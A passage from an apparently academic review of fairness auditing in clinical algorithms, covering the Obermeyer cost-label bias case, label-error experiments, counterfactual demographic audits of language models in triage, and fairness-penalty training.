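Obermeyer and colleagues compared the same scores with two outcomes, cost and the number of active chronic conditions.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Mean cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

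The costs differed by only 3% to 4%, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups. But at the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory tests and clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses depends on access to doctors, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.3 against 4.9), although they were sicker.

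The cause was lower spending on Black patients, who cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 after accounting for which conditions they had. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate these with their data.

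An audit that used cost as its label would therefore have passed the algorithm on calibration. Obermeyer and colleagues do not report error rates against cost, but a perfect predictor of cost would also satisfy equalised odds and every other bias-preserving metric. They too used calibration, a performance-dependent metric, but found the bias because they checked it against illness instead of cost.

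### How many more Black patients would qualify

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital automatically identified. To estimate this share without the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps between White patients just above the threshold and Black patients just below it. They gave the place to the Black patient whenever that patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

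That figure measures the size of the disparity, but a better model would probably not reach it. The simulation used conditions recorded during the year the algorithm was predicting, and no model would have that data in advance. It also moved Black patients, but not sick White patients, above the threshold.

A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on the hospital's data. The models differed only in their label, and none used race. The table shows results on held-out data for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

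| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did fairly well on the others. However, the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled between the first model and the third. A developer who looked only at these measures of accuracy might have missed how much the choice of label mattered.

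None of these labels measures who would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the study makes the same assumption without testing it. If nurses can do more for some conditions than for others, the sickest patients may not be the ones who benefit most.

### Doctors' decisions and the developer's response

The algorithm did not make the final decision. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients at each level of predicted risk but chosen them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). If the hospital had chosen the patients with the highest predicted number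 of chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health, which the test also measured. The researchers described this as an experiment and wrote that the team hoped to include such improvements in a future version of the product.

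The paper did not name the algorithm, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. Government Technology reported that New York's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading because the cost model was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide selection.

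The first point is correct but does not address the criticism, because the bias came from predicting cost. The second describes how hospitals were supposed to use the product. At this hospital, doctors had other information and could use their own judgement, but the enrolled group had almost the same racial mix as enrollment by score alone would have produced.

### Would a performance-independent metric have revealed the bias?

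Matos and colleagues use this case to illustrate performance-independent metrics, and suggest that developers might have found the disparity earlier if they had used one. The paper neither specifies a metric nor tests the suggestion, but the published figures allow a rough check.

The simplest candidate is statistical parity. Black patients accounted for 11,929 of the 100,009 patient-years, or 11.9%. About 3% of all patient-years, or 3,000, lie above the 97th percentile. If 17.7% of these belonged to Black patients, the hospital flagged:

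- 531 of 11,929 Black patient-years, a selection rate of 4.5%
- 2,469 of 88,080 White patient-years, a selection rate of 2.8%

The algorithm therefore flagged Black patients at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. Dividing 17.7% by 11.9% gives 1.5 because it compares Black patients with the whole cohort. Statistical parity fails, but in the wrong direction, because the algorithm appears to favour Black patients. Under the four-fifths guideline, the result would count as evidence of adverse impact on White patients, whose selection rate is 63% of the rate for Black patients. Enforcing parity without changing the number of places would have cut flags for Black patients from 531 to 358.

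Correcting the bias would make the violation larger. Assuming the held-out data had the same racial mix as the full cohort, the model trained on chronic conditions flagged Black patients at 2.7 times the rate of White patients. In the simulation that raised the Black share of flagged patients to 46.5%, the ratio was 6.4.

The case also fails the review's requirement that groups have equal risk for statistical parity to be used, because Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 1.20. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in lung cancer screening. In its data, 74% of Black people and 62% of White people had an estimated risk above the recommended threshold. Lowering the Black screening rate to 62% would deny screening to Black people who could expect to benefit from it.

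Comparing average scores would not have revealed the bias either, because the mean score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped that developers would check for "a parity of predictions" before using a product on patients, but this algorithm would have passed that check if the phrase is taken literally.

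A crude adjustment for illness also fails to reveal the unfairness, because the programme is for the sickest few per cent and a group's average is a poor measure of its sickest members. Dividing each group's selection rate by its average number of chronic conditions gives 2.3 flags per 100 conditions in both groups. Black patients had 1.6 times as many conditions as White patients on average, yet the model that ranked patients by predicted conditions flagged them at 2.7 times the rate.

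### Comparing equally sick patients

Testing conditional statistical parity directly requires selection rates at each level of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues do not publish these rates, but their cost figures suggest the likely result.

Care for Black patients cost an average of $8,442 a year and care for White patients $7,540, a difference of $902. But at the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less. If the health system had spent the same on equally sick patients, the average difference would have been roughly $902 + $1,801 = $2,703. A model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore give Black patients higher scores on average but lower scores than equally sick White patients. The real algorithm was imperfect but well calibrated for cost in both groups, so it very likely had the same bias.

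Both results can be true at once. Suppose, for example, that 20% of Black patients and 8% of White patients are severely ill.

| Selection rate | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| All other patients | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| **All patients** | **4.5%** | **2.8%** |

The bottom row matches the rates calculated from the study. Black patients are less likely to be flagged at either level of illness, but more likely to be flagged overall because more of them are severely ill.

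The study's main finding, that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, is closely related to a failure of conditional statistical parity but does not establish one. Suppose that equally sick patients had the same chance of each score, whatever their race. If the score were an imperfect guide to illness and Black patients were sicker on average, they would still tend to be sicker at each score. The spending gap is better evidence of a failure because it is a difference between patients with the same number of health conditions.

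The result also depends on choosing illness as the legitimate factor. The algorithm did not use race, so patients with identical inputs received identical scores whatever their race. An auditor who treated all the inputs as legitimate factors would have found perfect parity. Past spending alone would also have been a poor choice because, like the label, it reflects unequal access to care.

The review's suggestion is therefore right about conditional statistical parity, provided that the auditor compares equally ill patients, but wrong about the simpler metrics. A developer could have made this comparison before deployment, because the algorithm's inputs already included diagnoses. But the developer could also have used the same data to check calibration against illness, as the researchers did. Both checks required a measure of health other than cost.

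### Later analyses

The original study covered one hospital and compared only two racial groups. The developer's national analysis and a study of a different dataset both make it unlikely that the hospital was unusual. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) used a nationally representative survey and found that, among the 10% of patients with the highest spending, Black patients were in worse health than White patients. Models trained to predict high spending had the same bias. These findings support the explanation that cost is a biased label, but they do not show how large the bias is in other commercial products.

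Obermeyer and colleagues could not release patients' records, so they published synthetic data with similar statistical properties. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues used these data to test whether a developer could reduce the racial gap by adjusting for race while keeping the cost label. They built an approximate copy of the commercial score, accounted for race when fitting the model, and then made predictions as if every patient were of the same race. The gap in chronic conditions at equal scores narrowed only slightly.

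They had more success with a model that treated health as an unobserved quantity and estimated it from several imperfect measures, including cost and chronic conditions. Their abstract says that this removed the unfairness, but the body of the paper describes only a substantial improvement. As with the developer's new label, the test was partly circular because chronic conditions were used both to estimate health and to measure success. Chronic conditions are also only a stand-in for medical need, and *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) calls them a "reasonable choice of proxy".

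Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, found that when cost is the only available label, a model with fewer inputs can sometimes identify high-need patients better. They trained two models on the synthetic data to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs, including demographics, current health and past costs. The other used only the 128 inputs on current health. They counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients.

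Past spending helps to predict future spending, but it can mislead a model meant to find illness. Of two equally sick patients, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year too, perhaps only because they have better access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under a linearity assumption, leaving out an input makes predictions of the true outcome at least as accurate if the input's correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs among patients who are alike on all the other inputs. The developer can calculate the correlation with the label from the training data, but the correlation with the true outcome requires either a better measure of health or an assumption about it.

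## Experiments with faulty labels and with altered patient identities

The researchers who studied the cost algorithm had to work out from the outside what was wrong with it. In an experiment, researchers can introduce the fault themselves. They then know which labels are wrong, or that two patients differ only in their stated identity, so they can check whether a metric reveals the fault.

### Wrong labels and missing patients

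Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared two faults in training data. In one, they changed positive labels to negative for a share of the disadvantaged group, as if doctors had missed those cases. In the other, they removed a share of that group from the data. The share was 0%, 20%, 80% or 100%. They left the test data unchanged and trained each model ten times.

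Two of their seven datasets are clinical. ChestX-ray14 covers 14 findings on chest X-rays, and women are the disadvantaged group. Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 images from dermatology atlases. The model uses these to distinguish tumours, whether benign or malignant, from other skin conditions, and people with the darkest skin are the disadvantaged group. The other datasets concern income, employment, credit, crime rates and reoffending.

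| True-positive rate | Chest X-rays: men | Chest X-rays: women | Skin images: lighter skin | Skin images: darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaltered training data** | 46% | 44% | 70% | 61% |
| 20% of positive labels flipped | 49% | 40% | 70% | 53% |
| 80% flipped | 59% | 18% | 69% | 48% |
| 100% flipped | 52% | 3% | 70% | 42% |
| 20% of the disadvantaged group removed | 49% | 45% | 68% | 58% |
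| 80% removed | 45% | 42% | 68% | 57% |
| 100% removed | 45% | 39% | 69% | 58% |

Flipping every positive label for women almost stopped the model from detecting disease in women, whereas removing every woman from the training data reduced performance on women by only five percentage points. An overall score could miss the damage when fewer labels were flipped. With 20% of women's positive labels flipped, the average of sensitivity and specificity across all chest X-ray patients was 65%, compared with 64% for the unaltered data.

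Ceccon and colleagues conclude that including a group with mildly faulty labels can be worse than leaving it out, but the clinical evidence for this is weak. For the darkest skin, detection was 53% with a fifth of the labels flipped and 58% with nobody from that group in the training data, but results varied by about as much between training runs. For chest X-rays, the paper's tables are inconsistent about which option left the smaller gap. The researchers also warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. A group's absence should matter more where a disease looks different in that group, because the model then cannot learn that appearance from other patients.

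The damage stayed mostly within one group because the models could infer group membership from the images. A classifier trained to predict group membership had an AUROC of 0.998 for sex on the chest X-rays and 0.89 for skin type on the skin images. In the reoffending data, where race was harder to infer (AUROC 0.69), the faulty labels harmed both groups. After Ceccon and colleagues flipped every positive label for African-American defendants, one type of model no longer classified anyone of either race as unlikely to reoffend. The gap in true-positive rates fell from 18 points to zero, and the gap in selection rates from 26 points to zero. An auditor using either kind of metric would have found no disparity, although the model was useless because it gave every defendant the same classification.

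In the clinical datasets, mild label errors changed the gaps in selection rates only slightly. Flipping 20% of women's positive labels widened the gap in true-positive rates on chest X-rays from 1 to 9 points, but widened the gap in selection rates only from 0 to 2. A selection rate is calculated over all patients, and most of them do not have any given finding, so a change among the few who do has little effect on it. On the skin images, selection rates already differed by 15 points with the original labels, partly because tumours were more common in the images of lighter skin. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the gap to 17 points, and an auditor who saw only that figure could not have told how much of it came from faulty labels. Removing everyone with the darkest skin from the training data narrowed the gap to 9 points, although detection in that group became slightly worse.

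In practice, auditors rarely have unaltered test labels. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label errors can go unnoticed when the test data contain the same errors, but whether they do depends on the metric. The group-aware model in the earlier example flagged patients in group A but not equally sick patients in group B, yet it looked perfectly calibrated against the faulty record. The true-positive rates for those patients would still show a gap, with 100% in group A and 0% in group B, but an auditor might attribute it to group B's lower recorded risk. If the model can distinguish missed cases from diagnosed ones, as in the example of under-recorded illness, the gap in true-positive rates can also disappear.

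Ceccon and colleagues chose the flip rates to cover the range from 0% to 100%. Their results indicate what would happen if doctors missed a fifth of one group's cases, but they are not an estimate of how often doctors miss cases.

### The same predictions scored against two sets of labels

Labels can also change an audit's result when the model's predictions stay the same. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) demonstrated this in *False Confidence* with a segmentation model, which outlines anatomical structures in a scan. Experts take a long time to draw such outlines, so datasets often combine a few expert outlines with many automated ones. In CSpineSeg, a collection of 1,255 MRI scans of the neck from Duke University, a radiologist reviewed and revised the outlines for about 40% of the scans, and a model drew the rest.

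Juni and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of label and ran it on 76 test scans with expert outlines. They scored its output twice, once against the expert outlines and once against the outlines of a second model trained only on expert outlines from other scans. The score was the Dice coefficient, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), counted over the small volumes that make up a scan, where 1 means complete overlap.

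| Same predictions, 76 scans | Expert labels | Automated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Statistically significant group differences | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests |
| Gap between the best and worst age groups' median scores | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Gap between age groups in the share of scans scoring above 0.8 | 4.8 points | 0 points |

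The automated labels inflated the model's score because the model that produced them had learned from some of the same expert outlines and made similar mistakes. The higher score therefore measured how similar the two models were. The dataset's own automated labels seem to have the same effect. The mean score was 0.947 on the full test set of 228 scans, which implies a mean of about 0.972 on the 152 scans without expert outlines.

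All 11 significant differences concerned age, with patients over 60 scoring worst, but the gap between age groups was smaller with the automated labels than with the expert ones. Juni and colleagues attribute the reversal to lower variation within groups, which made a tiny gap easier to detect. Their figures support this only in part, since the gap shrank by about as much as the standard deviation. The test they used compares ranks, so its result depends on how consistently older patients scored below younger ones. A few badly outlined scans could have inflated the standard deviation without affecting the ranks much.

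Neither verdict is a good summary by itself. Scores were lowest for older patients against both sets of labels, but the difference was small, and Juni and colleagues attribute it to age-related degeneration of the spine. The lack of a significant result against expert labels does not prove that the groups' scores were equal, particularly for race, because only about 20 of the 76 scans came from Black patients. Reporting the size of each gap with its uncertainty would have avoided most of the confusion.

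Automated labels can also exaggerate a gap. In earlier breast MRI work that Juni and colleagues describe, the ratio between groups' success rates fell from 0.87 to 0.82 when researchers used automated labels with a separate bias against one group. An auditor could avoid labels by comparing the volumes that the model outlines in men and women, but this would not help much here. Men's vertebrae and discs are 23% to 24% larger, so even a perfect model would show a difference.

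### Searching for label errors without correct labels

If correct labels are unavailable, a model's disagreements with its own training labels may reveal where the errors are. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, adapted a method called confident learning to this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on four-fifths of the images and use it to predict outlines for the rest. Repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
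2. For pixels labelled as part of the structure, find the average probability that the model gave to that label, and use it as a threshold. Do the same for background pixels.
3. Count the pixels where the model contradicts the label with a probability above the threshold.
4. Divide this count by the area that the label and the model's outline cover together, then compare the average result between groups.

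The auditor can also check whether the disputed labels cover too much or too little.

Parikh and colleagues first tested the method on 30,000 photographs of faces, shrinking the outlines for a share of the women. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% when no outlines were shrunk to 9.3% when a quarter were and 15.0% when half were. For men it stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

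An ordinary audit, which compares how well the model's outlines match the labels in each group, would have been misleading on the same photographs. One such measure divides the area where the two outlines overlap by the total area they cover. When the share of faulty outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women on this measure fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points against the faulty labels but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points against the correct ones.

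Confident learning became less reliable when all the women's outlines were wrong. The model then learned to reproduce the faulty style, so the error rate for women fell relative to that for men, and the evidence that the outlines were too small weakened. A hospital that consistently under-records an illness in one group could create the same problem.

The method was also less informative on biomedical images. In a set of microscope images of cancer cells, switching one group to looser outlines affected only about 4% of pixels, and that group's suspected error rate went from 10.1% to 9.9%. In a set of 2,394 skin-lesion images, the suspected error rate was already 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers added any errors. This could mean that annotators did worse on darker skin, or that lesions are harder to outline there. The existing difference was large enough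 to obscure the added errors.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a different warning sign, based on how well a model separates positive from negative cases within each group and across groups. This measure rose with the share of flipped labels in nearly all their datasets, though barely in the reoffending data. They acknowledge that it may not be able to distinguish faulty labels from real differences between groups. Both methods can help a hospital decide which records an expert should check first, but they cannot replace the expert's review.

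### Giving a model the same case with a different patient

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can read a case description and recommend what to do. Auditors can change only the patient's stated identity and see whether the recommendation changes. They don't need to know the right answer, so the test is performance-independent. Unlike statistical parity, it compares two versions of the same case, so a difference in how sick the groups are cannot affect the result.

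The test can give a minimum error rate without any labels. If the patient's identity should make no difference, both versions have the same correct answer, so at least one answer is wrong in every pair whose answers differ. When the answers differ in 20% of pairs, at least 10% of all answers are wrong, although the auditor cannot tell which ones.

A model can pass the test and still be biased by faulty labels. The cost algorithm, for example, would have passed. The test resembles causal discrimination, one of the metrics that a model can satisfy even if it perfectly reproduces a biased record.

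Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a large audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account by Mount Sinai, where they did the work, describes nine language models tested on 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on matters such as urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

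*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing. We cannot tell from a ratio alone how many patients would be affected, since increases from 1% to 7% and from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

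In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 physician-checked emergency cases, presenting each case with each of 32 identity labels and once with no label. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as the older GPT-4o's did. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that the biases depended on the model and the task. One of them, Qwen, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less need for pain medication in women.

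### Bias or random variation

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and an auditor who ignores this may mistake random variation for bias. The problem is clear in *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage by Young and Matthews (2026). They built cases from real emergency department records, added invented first names and asked five models to rate urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. For 9,346 cases, they also created a second version with the opposite gender and a matching name.

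| Model | Pairs with different answers | Same, with name, age and gender removed | Changes against women per change against men | Gap in share of men and women rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 2.1 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.4 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.2 points |
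| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.4 points |

Before the test, Young and Matthews decided to treat a rate of changed answers below 5% as random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold. But they measured random variation directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 0.4% of its answers when they repeated 500 cases.

The column with identities removed is a rough check on the others. Without the name, age, gender and gendered pronouns, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining changes in the answers are probably random. If so, most of the changes in Gemini-3-Flash's answers came from the swapped identity, but the share of changed answers for Nemotron-3-Super, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2 is not evidence of gender bias. Nemotron-3-Super's instability would still be a good reason not to use it for triage.

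The direction of the changes is more informative, because random variation should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). The ratio fell to 1.00 when the researchers removed the identities. So the model treated women differently, although its overall rate of changed answers was the same with and without identities. Telling it to ignore demographics barely helped, leaving the ratio at 2.12.

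Comparing selection rates would have missed this bias. The gap in the share of patients rated 1 or 2 was below 3 percentage points for every model, within the limit of 5 that Young and Matthews had set. For DeepSeek-V3.1, about 1,120 pairs received different ratings, with the woman rated less urgent in roughly 765 and the man in roughly 355. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a selection rate, and changes between levels 3 and 4, for example, do not affect the share rated 1 or 2. A label-based check would also have missed the bias, because women and men at each urgency level had similar rates of hospital admission, with a largest gap of 1.3 points.

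The result also depends on how the case conveys identity. When Young and Matthews changed the gender but kept the name, Gemini-3-Flash's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.00, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was still 1.57. An auditor who changed only the stated gender would therefore have cleared Gemini-3-Flash.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares each case with a version that adds one phrase about the patient, such as their insurance or housing. It tries to avoid random variation by making the model always choose its most probable next word. This setting should work well for a model on the auditor's own computer, but the five models in *EQUITRIAGE* ran on remote services with a similar setting, and most still seem to have varied. Adding a phrase also makes the case longer, so a version with a neutral phrase would be a useful control.

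A later audit took random variation more fully into account and found no clear bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. They used six cases of their own and, for most of the models, 50 written by a clinician. Each case described a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either explicitly or through a name. They compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man in the same case, and measured how often answers changed when they repeated the same prompt.

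None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For estimated pain, the results ruled out a difference of one point on a ten-point scale in every comparison. The results for opioids were less precise, and a preliminary study of four models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

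This does not refute the study in *Nature Medicine*, which used other models, covered other decisions and included identities such as homelessness and sexual orientation. Results on pain have also varied over time. Young and Matthews recount that an early study found significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while a later one found none in GPT-4 and Gemini. Neither of their own audits included the strongest commercial models available by late 2026.

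These audits also cannot be used to estimate how many hospital patients receive biased advice. *EQUITRIAGE* used a sample balanced across urgency levels, so 16.8% of its cases had the most urgent rating in the original records, compared with 5.9% of real visits. The written cases also left out things that a triage nurse would notice, such as how hard the patient is breathing. The harm in a hospital would depend on which model it uses, what its notes include about patients and how often staff follow the advice.

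### When a different answer is justified

Some changes to a patient's details should change a model's answer. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg changed a model's answer about the starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner that doctors dose by weight. Changing a 24-year-old patient with diarrhoea from a man to a woman did not change the answer to a question about diagnosis.

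Sex is often medically relevant, so *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 22 cases involving pregnancy or sex-specific organs from its comparisons, but it kept other cases of abdominal pain. In a young woman, such pain can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous condition in which the embryo grows outside the womb. A model might be right to rate her as more urgent than a man with the same symptoms, but the audit would count the difference as a failure.

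The problem is harder with race, because adding race improved the calibration of the colorectal cancer model that Zink and colleagues studied. If an auditor changed only a patient's race, many of that model's estimates would change, and the model would fail the test. A model without race would pass, even though it would underestimate the risk for Black patients. The test therefore favours models that omit group membership, even where omitting it makes predictions worse.

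The link between income and scans is much harder to defend, because a patient's income doesn't affect what a scan can show. Cost might explain why a doctor orders fewer tests for a poorer patient, but a model that did the same would reproduce unequal access to care. For LGBTQIA+ patients, a higher average rate of distress could justify some extra screening. But *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences in the *Nature Medicine* study.

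The direction of a change is not enough to judge whether it is harmful. For example, a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient with pneumonia who has nowhere to recover, but might also wrongly dismiss the same patient's symptoms. In one triage audit that Young and Matthews summarise, the auditors could identify harmful changes only because they linked changed answers to patients' outcomes. They found harmful changes in priority for patients with a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use, but not for changes in race, language or insurance.

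## Model development: enforcing parity or comparing clinical benefit

The audits described so far test finished models, but developers can also train a model to satisfy a fairness metric. In large experiments on patient records, this has usually made predictions worse within the groups being compared. Developers can instead measure a model's clinical benefit in each group and judge the model by whether the worst-off groups gain.

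### Training with a fairness penalty

A model learns by adjusting its internal settings to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its estimates move away from the labels. To enforce fairness, a developer can add a second term:

total loss = prediction loss + penalty weight × size of the fairness violation

A weight of zero gives ordinary training. Raising the weight makes the estimates more alike across groups but reduces accuracy.

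*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) tested this approach on 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days | Age, sex, race and ethnicity |
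| Optum (US insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | Stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days | Age, sex |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care in Boston) | 26,170 | Death in intensive care; death in hospital; intensive care stay of more than three days; more than seven days | Age, sex, race and ethnicity |

For each combination, they trained neural networks with penalties aimed at statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. Half of the penalties compared the groups' whole distributions of estimates, and the other half compared only the averages. They used ten penalty weights between 0.001 and 10.

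With few exceptions, heavier penalties for violating equal opportunity or equalised odds worsened performance in every group, including the groups that the ordinary model had served worst. The estimates also became less well calibrated. In one case, readmission at Stanford, the heaviest equal-opportunity penalty by sex increased the violation it was meant to reduce, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

The statistical parity penalty had more varied effects, sometimes changing performance very little and seeming to help one group. The ordinary readmission model had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients at Stanford, the lowest of any racial or ethnic group, and the penalty raised it to 0.69. But the Stanford data contained only 7,813 Black patients, of whom 5.8% were readmitted within 30 days. The test set was a tenth of the data, so it probably included about 45 readmissions of Black patients, too few to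 rule out chance as the reason for the increase.

The ordinary readmission model was well calibrated in all of these groups, although its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across them. Pfohl and colleagues later showed that even an optimal model can have such gaps, because groups differ in their risk factors and in how disease presents. Penalizing the gaps as if they were faults damaged calibration. The 2020 study notes, however, that other techniques, which set a firm limit on the violation instead of adding a penalty, might reduce accuracy less.

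### Later work on statins

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues examined whether any training method would lead to better decisions about statins, which lower cholesterol. Their models used US insurance claims to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease. American guidelines use risks of 7.5% and 20% as thresholds.

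One study compared ordinary training on all patients with several alternatives: training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in AUROC or loss between groups, and giving more weight during training to whichever group the model currently performed worst on. Ordinary training typically produced the highest AUROC in every group, even when the alternative was designed to help the group with the worst performance.

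Some alternatives to ordinary training had a higher net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their harm. They did better because they were better calibrated at the threshold, but a developer can correct miscalibration more simply. For example, if patients with an estimated risk of 10% actually have a risk of 7.5%, a doctor who wants to treat at 7.5% can set the threshold at 10%. After this correction, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

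A heavy penalty for violating equalised odds pulled all the estimates towards the average risk, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Error rates became nearly equal across groups, but net benefit fell in each of them. Applying the same correction to the thresholds restored most of the lost benefit, but it also brought back differences in error rates at least as large as those under ordinary training. Much of the equality had therefore come from treating patients at the wrong level of risk.

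Pfohl and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the labels are equally accurate across groups and everyone above the threshold can receive treatment. Neither condition held for the cost algorithm.

*Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a review from June 2026, still recommends using penalties or equal-opportunity constraints during training to reduce differences in missed cases. It accepts that they may lower overall accuracy or improve results unevenly, and recommends that developers document these effects and justify them clinically. The experiments suggest a stricter test, which is to compare the constrained model with an unconstrained one after recalibrating both.

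### When clinicians choose the metric

In these experiments the researchers chose the metrics. For *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health* (2024), Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues asked six psychiatrists and two clinical psychologists which metrics mattered, then tried to improve two models' scores on them. Both models read clinical notes. One predicted violent incidents in the four weeks after admission to a Dutch psychiatric department, using notes from 4,280 admissions. The other recognised depression in the notes of American intensive care patients.

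The clinicians' choice of fairness metric depended on what would happen to a flagged patient. A false alarm from the violence model could lead to medication or restrictions on social contact, and all six clinicians who considered this model thought that men and women should have equal false-positive rates. They also preferred this metric in every head-to-head comparison. The depression model would only alert staff, and the most popular choice for it was equal true-positive rates. All eight clinicians opposed sacrificing overall accuracy for parity.

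The table shows the main results for violence. Men had the higher rate in every case, and a ratio of 1 would mean equality. The F1 score summarises how accurately the model classifies both violent and non-violent patients.

| Method | False-positive rate, women ÷ men | True-positive rate, women ÷ men | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reweighting the training data | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
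| Separate models for men and women | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Changing uncertain predictions after training | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

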